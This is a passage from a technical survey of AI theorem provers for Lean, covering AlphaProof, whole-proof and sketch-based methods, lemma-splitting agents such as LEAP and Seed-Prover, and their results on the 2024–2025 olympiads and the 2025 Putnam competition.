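A program called the matchmaker then chose which statements to work on and randomly assigned the system to either prove or disprove each one. It prioritized new statements and those the system solved only some of the time. It lowered the priority of statements that the system always proved or had failed on many times, and dropped those it had disproved. After each failure, it allowed a longer search. The matchmaker automatically kept the system working on statements near the limit of its ability, which Polu and colleagues had tried to do by collecting problems of varied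 difficulty.

The system trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with data from Mathlib, which made up a tenth of the total. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU processors for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. As training went on, the system needed less search to reach a given score. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 passes through the search tree, while early versions solved fewer with far more passes.

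### Training on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and similar problems, and another program makes systematic changes to the hypotheses and the conclusion. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

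Variants of a hard problem give the prover easier statements to work on. It may be able to prove some of them at the start, and it can learn methods from those proofs that it needs for the next ones.

The table shows results for different amounts of computation per problem. The olympiad column covers 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Putnam column covers 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

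| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F test | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 points to the olympiad score and 17 to the Putnam score, but it used 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search. The table does not show how many of these problems a plain search would have solved with the same budget. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics.

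### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

Past problems are an imperfect test because the network's pre-training text may have included discussions of them. Hubert and colleagues removed Lean code from that text and dropped training problems that were too similar to the benchmarks, but they could not exclude every discussion in ordinary language. For the 2024 olympiad, they stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the organisers released the problems.

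People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. One of the two combinatorics problems was so hard to formalise that experts did not manage it on the first day. As a side experiment, Hubert and colleagues ran the automatic translator, which correctly formalised problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaProof solved only these three, so it might have solved them without human translators.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A version of Gemini that could run Python code proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. After two to three days of training on variants of each problem, it proved the correct answers to all three, including problem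 6, which only five human contestants solved.

AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved problem 4. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it took 19 seconds once the problem was in its formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions by the olympiad's rules and gave each full points. The total was 28 out of 42, at the top of the silver-medal range and one point below gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Gowers called one of AlphaProof's constructions very impressive and beyond what he had thought possible.

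The score matches a silver medal, but contestants work under different conditions. They have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems, which they read in ordinary language. The judges accepted having people translate the problems into Lean because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve them in that form.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups. Competition problems suit the method because they use concepts that Mathlib already defines, and because people or models can write many variants of them. Research mathematicians often have to introduce new definitions first, and AlphaProof's training did not include that task.

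## Writing whole proofs with the help of informal reasoning

AlphaProof, like GPT-f, builds a proof one tactic at a time, while DeepSeek-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover write whole proofs. Whole-proof provers improved quickly in 2025, partly because they learned to reason in ordinary language before writing Lean.

### What whole proofs gain and lose

Generating whole proofs takes far fewer calls to the proof assistant than searching step by step. GPT-f sampled thousands of steps and had to wait for the proof assistant to check each one before continuing from it, while a prover that writes whole proofs needs one check per attempt. GPUs can write many attempts at once, and CPUs can check them later.

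When a model writes a whole proof at once, one mistake ruins the attempt. If a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of writing each one correctly, it writes the whole proof correctly about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). A search that samples eight steps at each goal has a 96% chance of sampling at least one correct step at all ten goals. It would need only 80 samples if it always followed a correct step. But Lean rejects only the steps that break its rules, so the search also has to find out which of the legal steps lead to a proof.

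A model can partly make up for not seeing the goals by writing down what it expects to have proved. In Lean, the line `have h : P := by` states an intermediate fact P, names it `h` and starts its proof. Isabelle proofs usually state such facts too.

### Baldur: whole proofs and repair

*Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes a whole Isabelle proof from the theorem statement. The researchers built it by fine-tuning Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. They left the intermediate goals out of the training data, arguing that Isabelle proofs, unlike many Rocq proofs, are readable without them.

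They tested Baldur on 6,336 theorems, mostly from the Archive of Formal Proofs.

| Model | Input | Attempts per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | statement | 16 | 34.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | statement, then repair | 8, each with one repair | 36.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | statement | 64 | 40.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | statement and preceding lines of the file | 64 | 47.5% |
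| 62 billion parameters | statement and preceding lines of the file | 64 | 47.9% |

The step-by-step language model in the Thor paper proved 39.0% of a random sample from the same test set. It took 216 seconds per theorem on a TPU, while Baldur took about 35 seconds on the same hardware to write 64 candidate proofs, not counting proof checking in either case. Whole-proof generation therefore matched search in about a sixth of the time, but with a model more than ten times as large.

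Giving the model the preceding lines of the file added almost seven points. These lines often contain a similar theorem with its proof, and in three of five cases that First and colleagues inspected, the model had copied and adapted such a proof.

For repair, they trained a second model on failed proofs. Its input was the theorem, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and its target was the human proof. In one failed proof about sums over a set, Isabelle reported that it could not work out which induction rule to use in line 1. Writing eight proofs and repairing each one proved 1.5 percentage points more of the theorems than writing 16 proofs. A repair model that was not given the error messages did no better than writing new proofs, so the gain came from the messages and not from the second try.

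Thor alone proved 57.0% of the theorems. Baldur, which used no hammer, proved enough of the rest to bring the combined total to 65.7%.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove: a proof with gaps

Baldur has to write every detail of a proof itself. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, left the details to automated provers. Albert Jiang had also led the work on Thor. The method has three stages:

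1. A person or a language model writes an informal proof, the draft.
2. Codex translates the draft into a formal proof sketch, which states the main intermediate facts and leaves their proofs open.
3. Automated provers try to fill each gap.

One of their examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square: (a − 5/28)² is at least zero, and multiplying it by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows. The original sketch is in Isabelle, and a shortened version in Lean looks like this:

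```lean
theorem quadratic_bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  -- a square is never negative
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  -- multiply the square out
  have h₂ : 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 = 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  -- 25/28 is less than 1
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith`, which combines linear inequalities, proves the theorem from `h₁` and `h₂`. The library theorem `sq_nonneg` fills the first of the two remaining gaps, and `ring` fills the second. The difficult part is choosing the number 5/28, which the sketch already contains.

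Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, explains how a program handles the gaps in a Lean proof sketch. The program first has Lean check that the facts stated in the sketch together imply the theorem. It then turns each gap into a separate theorem, sends that to a prover and pastes the finished proof back into the sketch. Lean's check does not show that the facts are true or easier to prove than the theorem. In one of Davis's examples, GPT-5 sketched a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The sketch has five gaps, and the last one is the theorem itself, although a prover could use the four earlier facts to fill it.

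Jiang and colleagues tested their method on miniF2F, with 100 sketches per problem. They used 11 standard tactics and then Sledgehammer to fill the gaps. Codex had three example translations in its prompt and no further training.

| Method | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tactics and Sledgehammer, without a sketch | 20.9% |
| Complete proof by Codex from a human draft, without gaps | 30.3% |
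| Sketch by Codex without a draft | 34.0% |
| Sketch from a Minerva draft (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
| Sketch from a human draft | 39.3% |

Leaving gaps for the automated provers raised the score by nine points, and writing an informal draft raised it by about five. The best result was four points above the previous best in Isabelle, which Thor reached after expert iteration on translated problems.

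### Provers that reason before they write

In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, separate programs do the informal reasoning, the translation and the gap filling. In 2025 several groups trained a single model to do all three. The model first reasons at length, usually in a mixture of ordinary language and pieces of Lean, and then writes the final proof, which is the only part Lean checks. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) had already reported that its model proved more theorems when it reasoned in words before each proof step.

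The table shows the share of miniF2F's test problems that three of these provers solved. All three groups used corrected versions of the benchmark that differed slightly. A dash marks a figure that the developers did not report.

| Prover | Parameters | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
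| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | – | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover built by training Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, with large-scale reinforcement learning. Stanislas Polu, who built GPT-f, is a co-author. The model drafts and revises pieces of Lean inside its reasoning, so some of the trial and error that a search program would organise takes place in the text it writes. According to the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the Kimina team made its starting data by collecting formal proofs with their informal counterparts and having general-purpose models write the reasoning that connects them.

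Wang, Unsal and colleagues also released a version with 7 billion parameters, distilled from the large one. With one attempt per problem, it solved 52.5%, almost the same as the large model. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 70.8%, seven points less than the large model. The large model's advantage therefore came from problems that it solved only occasionally. The researchers describe this as the first clear gain from model size in neural theorem proving, although GPT-f had also improved when its size increased from 160 to 774 million parameters.

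Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) built the starting data for *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* from proof sketches. Given a theorem in Lean, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about it in words and then wrote a sketch of `have` statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters tried to fill each gap, using the earlier facts as hypotheses. The researchers kept problems that this prover could not solve directly but whose gaps it could all fill. They joined DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to the completed proofs, producing a few hundred examples in which the reasoning and the Lean proof follow the same plan. The gaps also became training problems.

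They fine-tuned the 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and on a much larger set of proofs without reasoning, collected by expert iteration. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, and each proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Training reinforced the proofs that scored better than the rest of the group, so it needed no value function. The model often reasoned its way to one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so early in this stage a second reward penalised proofs that left out facts from the plan. Ren and colleagues report that this second reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

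The model can also write proofs without reasoning first. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 73.8% of the problems this way and 82.4% with reasoning. Reasoning makes the output about nine times as long, 6,752 tokens on average against 762, but the extra computation alone does not seem to explain the gain. Without reasoning, the model solved only 78.3% even with 8,192 attempts, which use roughly 6.2 million tokens per problem, compared with 216,000 for 32 attempts with reasoning. The comparison is not completely clean, because the reinforcement learning trained only the reasoning mode.

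On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition, the model solved 49 of 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Ren and colleagues report that the small model, without reasoning, solved 13 problems that the large one missed, and attribute this to a technique it had discovered. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, users rechecked the two proofs printed as examples and found both incomplete.

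The model's other proofs impressed the users but could be repetitive. The mathematician Floris van Doorn quoted an excerpt that proves p = 2 three times within twelve lines. Restating facts may help when the model has no access to a list of those already available.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtained higher scores with much smaller models. They fine-tuned the general-purpose models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including the 671-billion-parameter version. Their 8-billion-parameter model, which had learned from that version's proofs, beat it on miniF2F.

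The team then made training problems of suitable difficulty, a method they call scaffolding. When the prover failed on a problem, a Lean tactic turned the unproved goals in the failed attempt into new theorem statements. Some of these statements are false, so the team also added the negation of each. In a second procedure, a language model wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. The team also trained a better translator, because over 80% of the unsolved problems they had sampled from an existing dataset were incorrect translations. Their translator translated 228 of 300 test problems correctly, compared with 161 for Kimina's.

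In the reinforcement learning stage, half of the tasks were to write a proof and half were to correct a failed one after reading Lean's error messages. Training used only problems that the model solved sometimes, but no more than 75% of the time. As training went on, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer in 32 attempts, because its attempts had become too similar. Lin and colleagues counteracted this by averaging the model's parameters from before and after training, which brought back some variety.

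Two rounds of correction raised the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, with 32 attempts per problem. This overstates the benefit, since correcting a proof also takes computation. Leang and colleagues, who built Pythagoras-Prover, treat 32 attempts with correction as using about as much computation as 64 without. With 64 attempts and no correction, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 89.8%, so correction gained one or two problems for about the same computation. Correction helped more on PutnamBench, where it raised the number solved from 43 to 57 out of 644. With 184 attempts and correction, the model solved 86.

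Lin and colleagues also allowed up to five corrections and a longer text. The model then solved 92.7% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, slightly more than the 92.2% it reached in 8,192 attempts without correction. Removing Lean's error messages from the prompt lowered the score considerably, as it had for Baldur, while removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered it only slightly.

### Does a good informal proof make the formal one easy?

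These methods assume that a good informal proof gives a model most of what it needs to write a formal one. Draft, Sketch, and Prove already gave some reason to doubt this. Of the 488 problems in miniF2F, the method solved 200 with human drafts, 199 with drafts from the largest version of Minerva, and 199 with drafts from a version about a ninth of that size. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty had shifted from writing the drafts to translating them and filling the gaps.

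The drafts did not have to be correct either. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful formal proofs. Of these, 29 were correct, 16 contained a clear mistake and 5 only restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the formal proof made little use of the draft. In the other eight, Codex left out or corrected the mistake. The method proved one olympiad problem with a Minerva draft but not with the human proof, perhaps because the human proof left gaps too large for the automated provers.

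*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more directly on 60 olympiad-style problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced, which Lean experts had formalised by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, tried to prove each one 128 times from the formal statement alone. In a second test, it also received a correct informal proof and only had to translate it into Lean.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic problems | Advanced problems |
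|---|---|---|
| Solved in 128 attempts, statement only | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Solved in 128 attempts, with a correct informal proof | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Average success per attempt, statement only | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Average success per attempt, with a correct informal proof | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The informal proofs did not increase the number of problems solved, which was six basic and one advanced in both tests, but they did make some attempts more likely to succeed. Because only one advanced problem was solved, the averages imply that about 6% of the attempts at it succeeded without an informal proof and about 24% with one.

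Kung and colleagues conclude that the model is limited by its ability to write valid Lean, not by its mathematical reasoning. They add that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved 55.2% of the basic problems and 17.6% of the advanced ones in ordinary language, with one attempt at each. This is weaker support than the translation test because it concerns an older model, which also failed on most of the advanced problems. The translation test is limited too, because 14 of its 60 problems are in geometry, which is particularly hard to formalise in Lean, and Gemini proved none of these from the statement alone. The test also covers only one model, which had no special training in Lean.

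DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did have such training, and reasoning in words helped it a great deal. This may be because its reasoning is a plan for a Lean proof, with the facts to state and the order to prove them in. A solution written for olympiad judges leaves out much of what a Lean proof needs, such as the names of library theorems, conversions between kinds of numbers, and obvious cases.

Even for DeepSeek's models, finding answers informally was still somewhat easier than writing formal proofs. On 15 recent problems from the AIME, an American school competition, DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to eight, by majority vote over 16 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was given the correct answers and proved six of the problems in up to 512 attempts. Ren and colleagues see this as a sign that the gap is closing, but the two tasks differ because an AIME answer can be correct without a proof.

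Gemini had to write each translation in one output and could not correct it. LEAP, the agent that Kung and colleagues built around the same model, also writes an informal proof before a formal one, but it sends Lean's error messages back to the model and splits a theorem into lemmas when a direct attempt fails.

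## Agents that split a theorem into lemmas and work with the compiler

A prover agent, such as LEAP, runs one or more language models in a loop with the proof assistant, often for hours, until the proof assistant accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out. Baldur and Goedel-Prover-V2 could already use error messages to correct a failed proof. An agent can also change its plan partway through, and it keeps every lemma (an intermediate theorem that helps prove another) it has proved.

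### The loop

Most agents repeat some version of these steps:

1. A model plans the proof in ordinary language.
2. It states the necessary lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and proves the theorem from them.
3. It writes a proof of one lemma.
4. Lean compiles the proof and either accepts it or returns error messages.
5. The model reads the errors and revises the proof. If it keeps failing, it revises the lemma or the whole plan.

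The second step produces a proof sketch, as in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. That method never revised a sketch after a failure.

Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, describe one run of their agent on a theorem by William Burnside about groups of permutations. The first plan consisted of the theorem and five lemmas. The agent soon proved four of the lemmas. Its file for the fifth compiled, but a separate call to the language model found that the file proved a weaker statement than the plan required. The planning model rewrote the lemma and moved the missing part into a new one. The agent couldn't prove the new lemma within its limit, so the planning model split it. A later check found that one lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan grew from the original 6 statements to 12, then 21, then 32, and the agent proved the remaining ones, starting with the simplest.

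This system gives the model one statement and one task per call. Li and colleagues chose this design because language models recall details and follow instructions less reliably as their input grows.

### Why splitting a proof helps

Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and a model has a 30% chance of proving each one per attempt. If it writes all five proofs in one output, it succeeds with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%, so it needs about 412 attempts on average. If the agent instead keeps each lemma once it has a proof, each lemma takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average, and all five take about 17. Those attempts are also shorter, because each covers only one lemma.

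This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. But a model may repeat the same mistake, so a lemma with 20 failed attempts is probably harder than average. The calculation also assumes that the split is correct, meaning that the lemmas are true and together imply the theorem. A sketch that Lean accepts can still contain a false lemma, and every attempt to prove that lemma is wasted.

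The benefit of splitting a theorem also depends on the hardest lemma. If each attempt has a 30% chance of proving any of the first four lemmas but a 1% chance of proving the fifth, the fifth alone takes 100 attempts on average. Several agents therefore split a lemma again when they cannot prove it.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Two formal systems, Seed-Prover and Aristotle, each solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 olympiad, although Seed-Prover finished one of them after the deadline. The gold medal cutoff for human contestants was equal to full marks on five problems.

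Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, describe a model built at ByteDance that writes its lemmas as separate statements before the main theorem. Lean can then compile each lemma on its own. The program stores the proved ones in a pool, so a lemma from one attempt can help another. Seed-Prover has three settings:

- **Light:** The model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. This takes one to two hours. It was enough for a 2022 olympiad problem that the model could otherwise prove only with 8,192 separate attempts.
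- **Medium:** The program also runs a light search on each difficult lemma that the main attempt could not prove.
- **Heavy:** The model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. For an unknown function, these might be that it is injective or periodic. The program tries to prove or disprove each one, which takes days and yields several thousand facts. It then gives the model a few hundred of the most promising ones to use in the main proof.

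In the heavy setting, the model explores the problem without needing a plan for the whole proof, and looks for a use for the results later. Chen, Gu and colleagues found that the lemmas hardest to prove were often crucial to the final proof, so the program favours them.

At the olympiad, human experts translated the problems into Lean, and a separate ByteDance program solved the geometry problem in two seconds. Seed-Prover proved three more problems before the deadline, which gave ByteDance four solutions, one short of gold. It proved another after the deadline. On 155 past olympiad problems, Seed-Prover solved 121, including 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

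Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, proves lemmas one step at a time with a tree search and a model of more than 200 billion parameters. To supply the lemmas, a language model writes an informal proof, rewrites it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates their statements into Lean. The search tries the lemmas first and then the theorem. If it fails to prove the theorem, the language model receives the list with the proved lemmas marked and adds new ones. Aristotle also retrains the search model on its own attempts at the problem, much as AlphaProof does.

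According to *Aristotle*, this process can repair a flawed informal proof. The system's informal proof for Problem 4, which is about an infinite sequence of positive integers, confused sequences that decrease at some point with sequences that decrease at every step. While translating the argument into Lean, the system corrected the mistake and kept the main idea.

People translated the olympiad problems into Lean for Aristotle too, and a separate program handled geometry. Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and Aristotle writes single steps, yet both solved problems 1 through 5 but not problem 6. This suggests that their shared use of lemmas and repeated feedback from Lean matters more than that difference. Both also used a great deal of computation, which could explain part of their success.

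### Splitting the lemmas again

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plan the proof and write sketches, and a specialised prover, such as Goedel-Prover-V2, to write most of the formal proofs. The prover first makes four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, Gemini searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a sketch, and the program turns each gap in the sketch into a separate theorem.

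The prover gets four attempts at each of these. If all four fail, Gemini assesses whether the statement is true and well formulated. If it finds a problem, the program goes back and revises the sketch. Otherwise, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's feedback. If that fails too, the program splits the statement in the same way, up to five levels deep.

On miniF2F's test problems, the prover alone solved 75% in four attempts. Hilbert solved 98.4% with up to two levels of splitting and 99.2% with up to five. Part of this gain comes from using more computation, since Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 92.2% without splitting when it makes 8,192 attempts.

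In Hilbert, the planning model mattered more than the prover. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as the planner and the same prover, it solved 88, about the same as the 86 of 644 that Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved without a planner.

ByteDance's next system also splits theorems recursively. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the prover itself to work as an agent. The prover submits one lemma at a time to Lean, and the program saves those that compile, so the model doesn't have to write them again. It can also search Mathlib and run Python code, with at most 28 tool calls per attempt. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

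A second model learned to turn informal proofs into sketches. Training rewarded a sketch only if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted it, and a language model scored its quality high enough. A sketch automatically failed the quality check if any lemma seemed false. In the full system, the prover tries to prove and disprove each lemma. If it disproves a lemma, the system revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system writes an informal proof and a sketch for that lemma.

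Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of PutnamBench's 660 problems, using about ten days per problem on one Nvidia H20 processor. The original Seed-Prover solved 331 of 657, using about 18 days per problem. Without the sketches that recursively split theorems into lemmas, the new prover solved 359, still more than the original.

### LEAP's graph of goals and lemmas

LEAP uses only a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both to plan proofs and to write Lean. It stores the whole state of the work in a graph of goals and decompositions, which are proof sketches that each reduce a goal to several lemmas. The graph works like the AND/OR trees of earlier provers, with decompositions in place of tactics.

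LEAP's graph stores each lemma once, and any number of decompositions can use it. If two plans for the same theorem both need a certain function to be injective, a proof found for one plan also counts for the other. In a tree, the agent might have to prove injectivity twice.

For each open goal, LEAP works as follows:

1. The program reads the goal, its dependencies and related lemmas from the graph.
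2. Gemini writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it with Lean's error messages and a search of Mathlib.
3. If this fails, Gemini writes a blueprint, an informal plan that lists lemmas, and turns it into a Lean sketch. The sketch must prove the goal completely from the lemmas, and only the lemmas themselves may contain `sorry`.
4. Lean checks the sketch. A separate call to the model, the reviewer, then judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof.
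5. The program adds the sketch to the graph, unless this would create a circle. If lemma A depended on lemma B and B on A, both would look finished although neither had a proof.
6. LEAP moves on to the new lemmas, and goes back to try another plan if it gets stuck.

Mathematicians use similar blueprints to organise large projects such as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. LEAP's blueprints can also include lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but a later one might.

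### What the parts of LEAP contribute

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, their benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems. They compared it with other agents, including Numina-Lean-Agent, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a set of tools for Lean. Each agent had two runs per problem, and the two models without an agent had 128 attempts. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of the score for its half of the benchmark.

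| Prover | Basic half | Advanced half |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without the shared graph | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

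LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory, but only two of the eight advanced problems in combinatorics and two of the 14 geometry problems.

Three experiments show where these results come from. The first tested the direct-proof step alone on the basic half. With one attempt and up to 20 revisions based on Lean's feedback, Gemini solved 11 of the 30 problems, compared with six in 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 did not benefit from revisions, solving two problems with them and three without.

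In the second experiment, Kung and colleagues removed only lemma sharing. LEAP then solved 22 basic problems instead of 25, and 12 advanced problems instead of 17. Of the five advanced problems lost, two were in algebra, two in number theory and one in geometry. The loss fits the idea that long proofs benefit most from reusing lemmas, although with two runs per problem, some of it could be chance.

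The third experiment removed the reviewer, but only for problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP solved A5 within two runs with the reviewer and failed in eight runs without it. In one failed run, the goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. LEAP reduced this goal to a lemma with the definitions written out, then reduced that lemma to the original goal under a new name, with the definitions folded back in. Lean accepted both reductions because each was logically valid, and LEAP repeated them until its budget ran out. This run shows the kind of loop the reviewer prevents, but one problem isn't enough to tell how often the reviewer matters.

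The choice of model also matters a lot, as the two rows for Numina-Lean-Agent show. That agent was designed around Claude, so switching to Gemini may have put it at a disadvantage. LEAP scored 90.0% on the basic half in a single evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5, using Gemini as an adviser. Its lead over Numina-Lean-Agent in the table may therefore partly reflect the difference in models.

### The December 2025 Putnam competition

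The 2025 competition took place on December 6, with six problems in each of two three-hour sessions. The median human score was 2 points out of 120 and the best was 110.

The startup Axiom Math entered AxiomProver, a system of many cooperating agents. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the problems as each session began. AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 by the end of the exam and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) in the following days. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports solutions to 11 problems, all but A5, within nine hours. Numina-Lean-Agent had solved all 12 by January 2026, and LEAP and MerLean-Prover did so later.

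The table adds up the times for all 12 problems. A dash marks a figure that the developers did not report.

| Agent | Total time | Time for A5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 2,682 minutes | 518 minutes | 105 million |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 3,889 minutes | 2,040 minutes | – |
| LEAP | 822 minutes | 122 minutes | about 28 million |
| MerLean-Prover | 789 minutes | 235 minutes | – |

These times are hard to compare. Numina-Lean-Agent did one thing at a time, while AxiomProver ran several agents. Axiom Math's proof page, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, both solved during the exam. Both times exceed a three-hour session, so they may be totals across agents running in parallel. Kung and colleagues also warn that developers count tokens differently. LEAP and MerLean-Prover used newer models than Numina-Lean-Agent did, and those models' training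 data may have included published solutions. This concern doesn't apply to the eight problems AxiomProver solved during the exam.

A5 was the hardest problem for most of these systems. It asks which patterns of ups and downs the most permutations share. For example, the permutation 2, 3, 1 goes up, then down. The answer is the patterns that alternate between up and down. The natural proof cuts a permutation at its largest or smallest number and treats the two pieces separately. Axiom's mathematicians could explain this proof in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's Lean version has 2,054 lines because it must handle every special case and all the counting explicitly.

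AxiomProver also found approaches that its developers had not. Problem A4 is to find the smallest size of matrix that allows 2,025 matrices to commute in a particular circular pattern. Axiom's mathematicians suspected that the answer was 3 but had no general construction. AxiomProver reduced the problem to finding 2,025 directions in space, in a circular order where only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of its Lean code proves that such directions exist.

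Numina-Lean-Agent shows how much an informal plan can help. It combines Claude Opus 4.5 with tools that display Lean's goals, search for theorems and ask other models for advice. One of the tools has Gemini write an informal proof, check it three times and revise it until all three checks pass, for up to 20 rounds. The agent solved four of the 12 problems without this tool and 11 with it. On B4, Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that revising one informal proof led to a formal proof after five rounds, while writing new informal proofs from scratch had not led to one after ten.

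The last problem was A5, and in several experiments the model had got stuck on its key lemma. The agent solved it after a separate subagent, with a fresh context, worked on that lemma alone, using hints from GPT-5.2. This took 34 hours.

### Who chose the settings?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues write that they gave most problems a budget of about $50, but A5 about $1,000 and B6 about $300. After Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, announced the result on the Lean community's chat server, Joseph Myers, who had helped mark AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, asked who had made these choices. He described three possibilities:

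- The developers froze the system before the exam, and it made all later choices itself.
- People chose the settings after seeing the problems but ran the system only once.
- People adjusted the settings after watching earlier attempts fail.

Myers would call the first a genuine AI solution. He thought the third was much more like a collaboration between people and AI.

Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were done, and that the agent itself had decided to move the difficult lemma into a new file. The paper gives a different impression, saying that the team adopted the subagent strategy because it suspected the model's context had grown too long. Liu's reply does not address the earlier failed experiments. If the paper's account is accurate, the solution to A5 is closest to Myers's third possibility. The question matters less for the other 11 problems, which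 the agent solved without a subagent.

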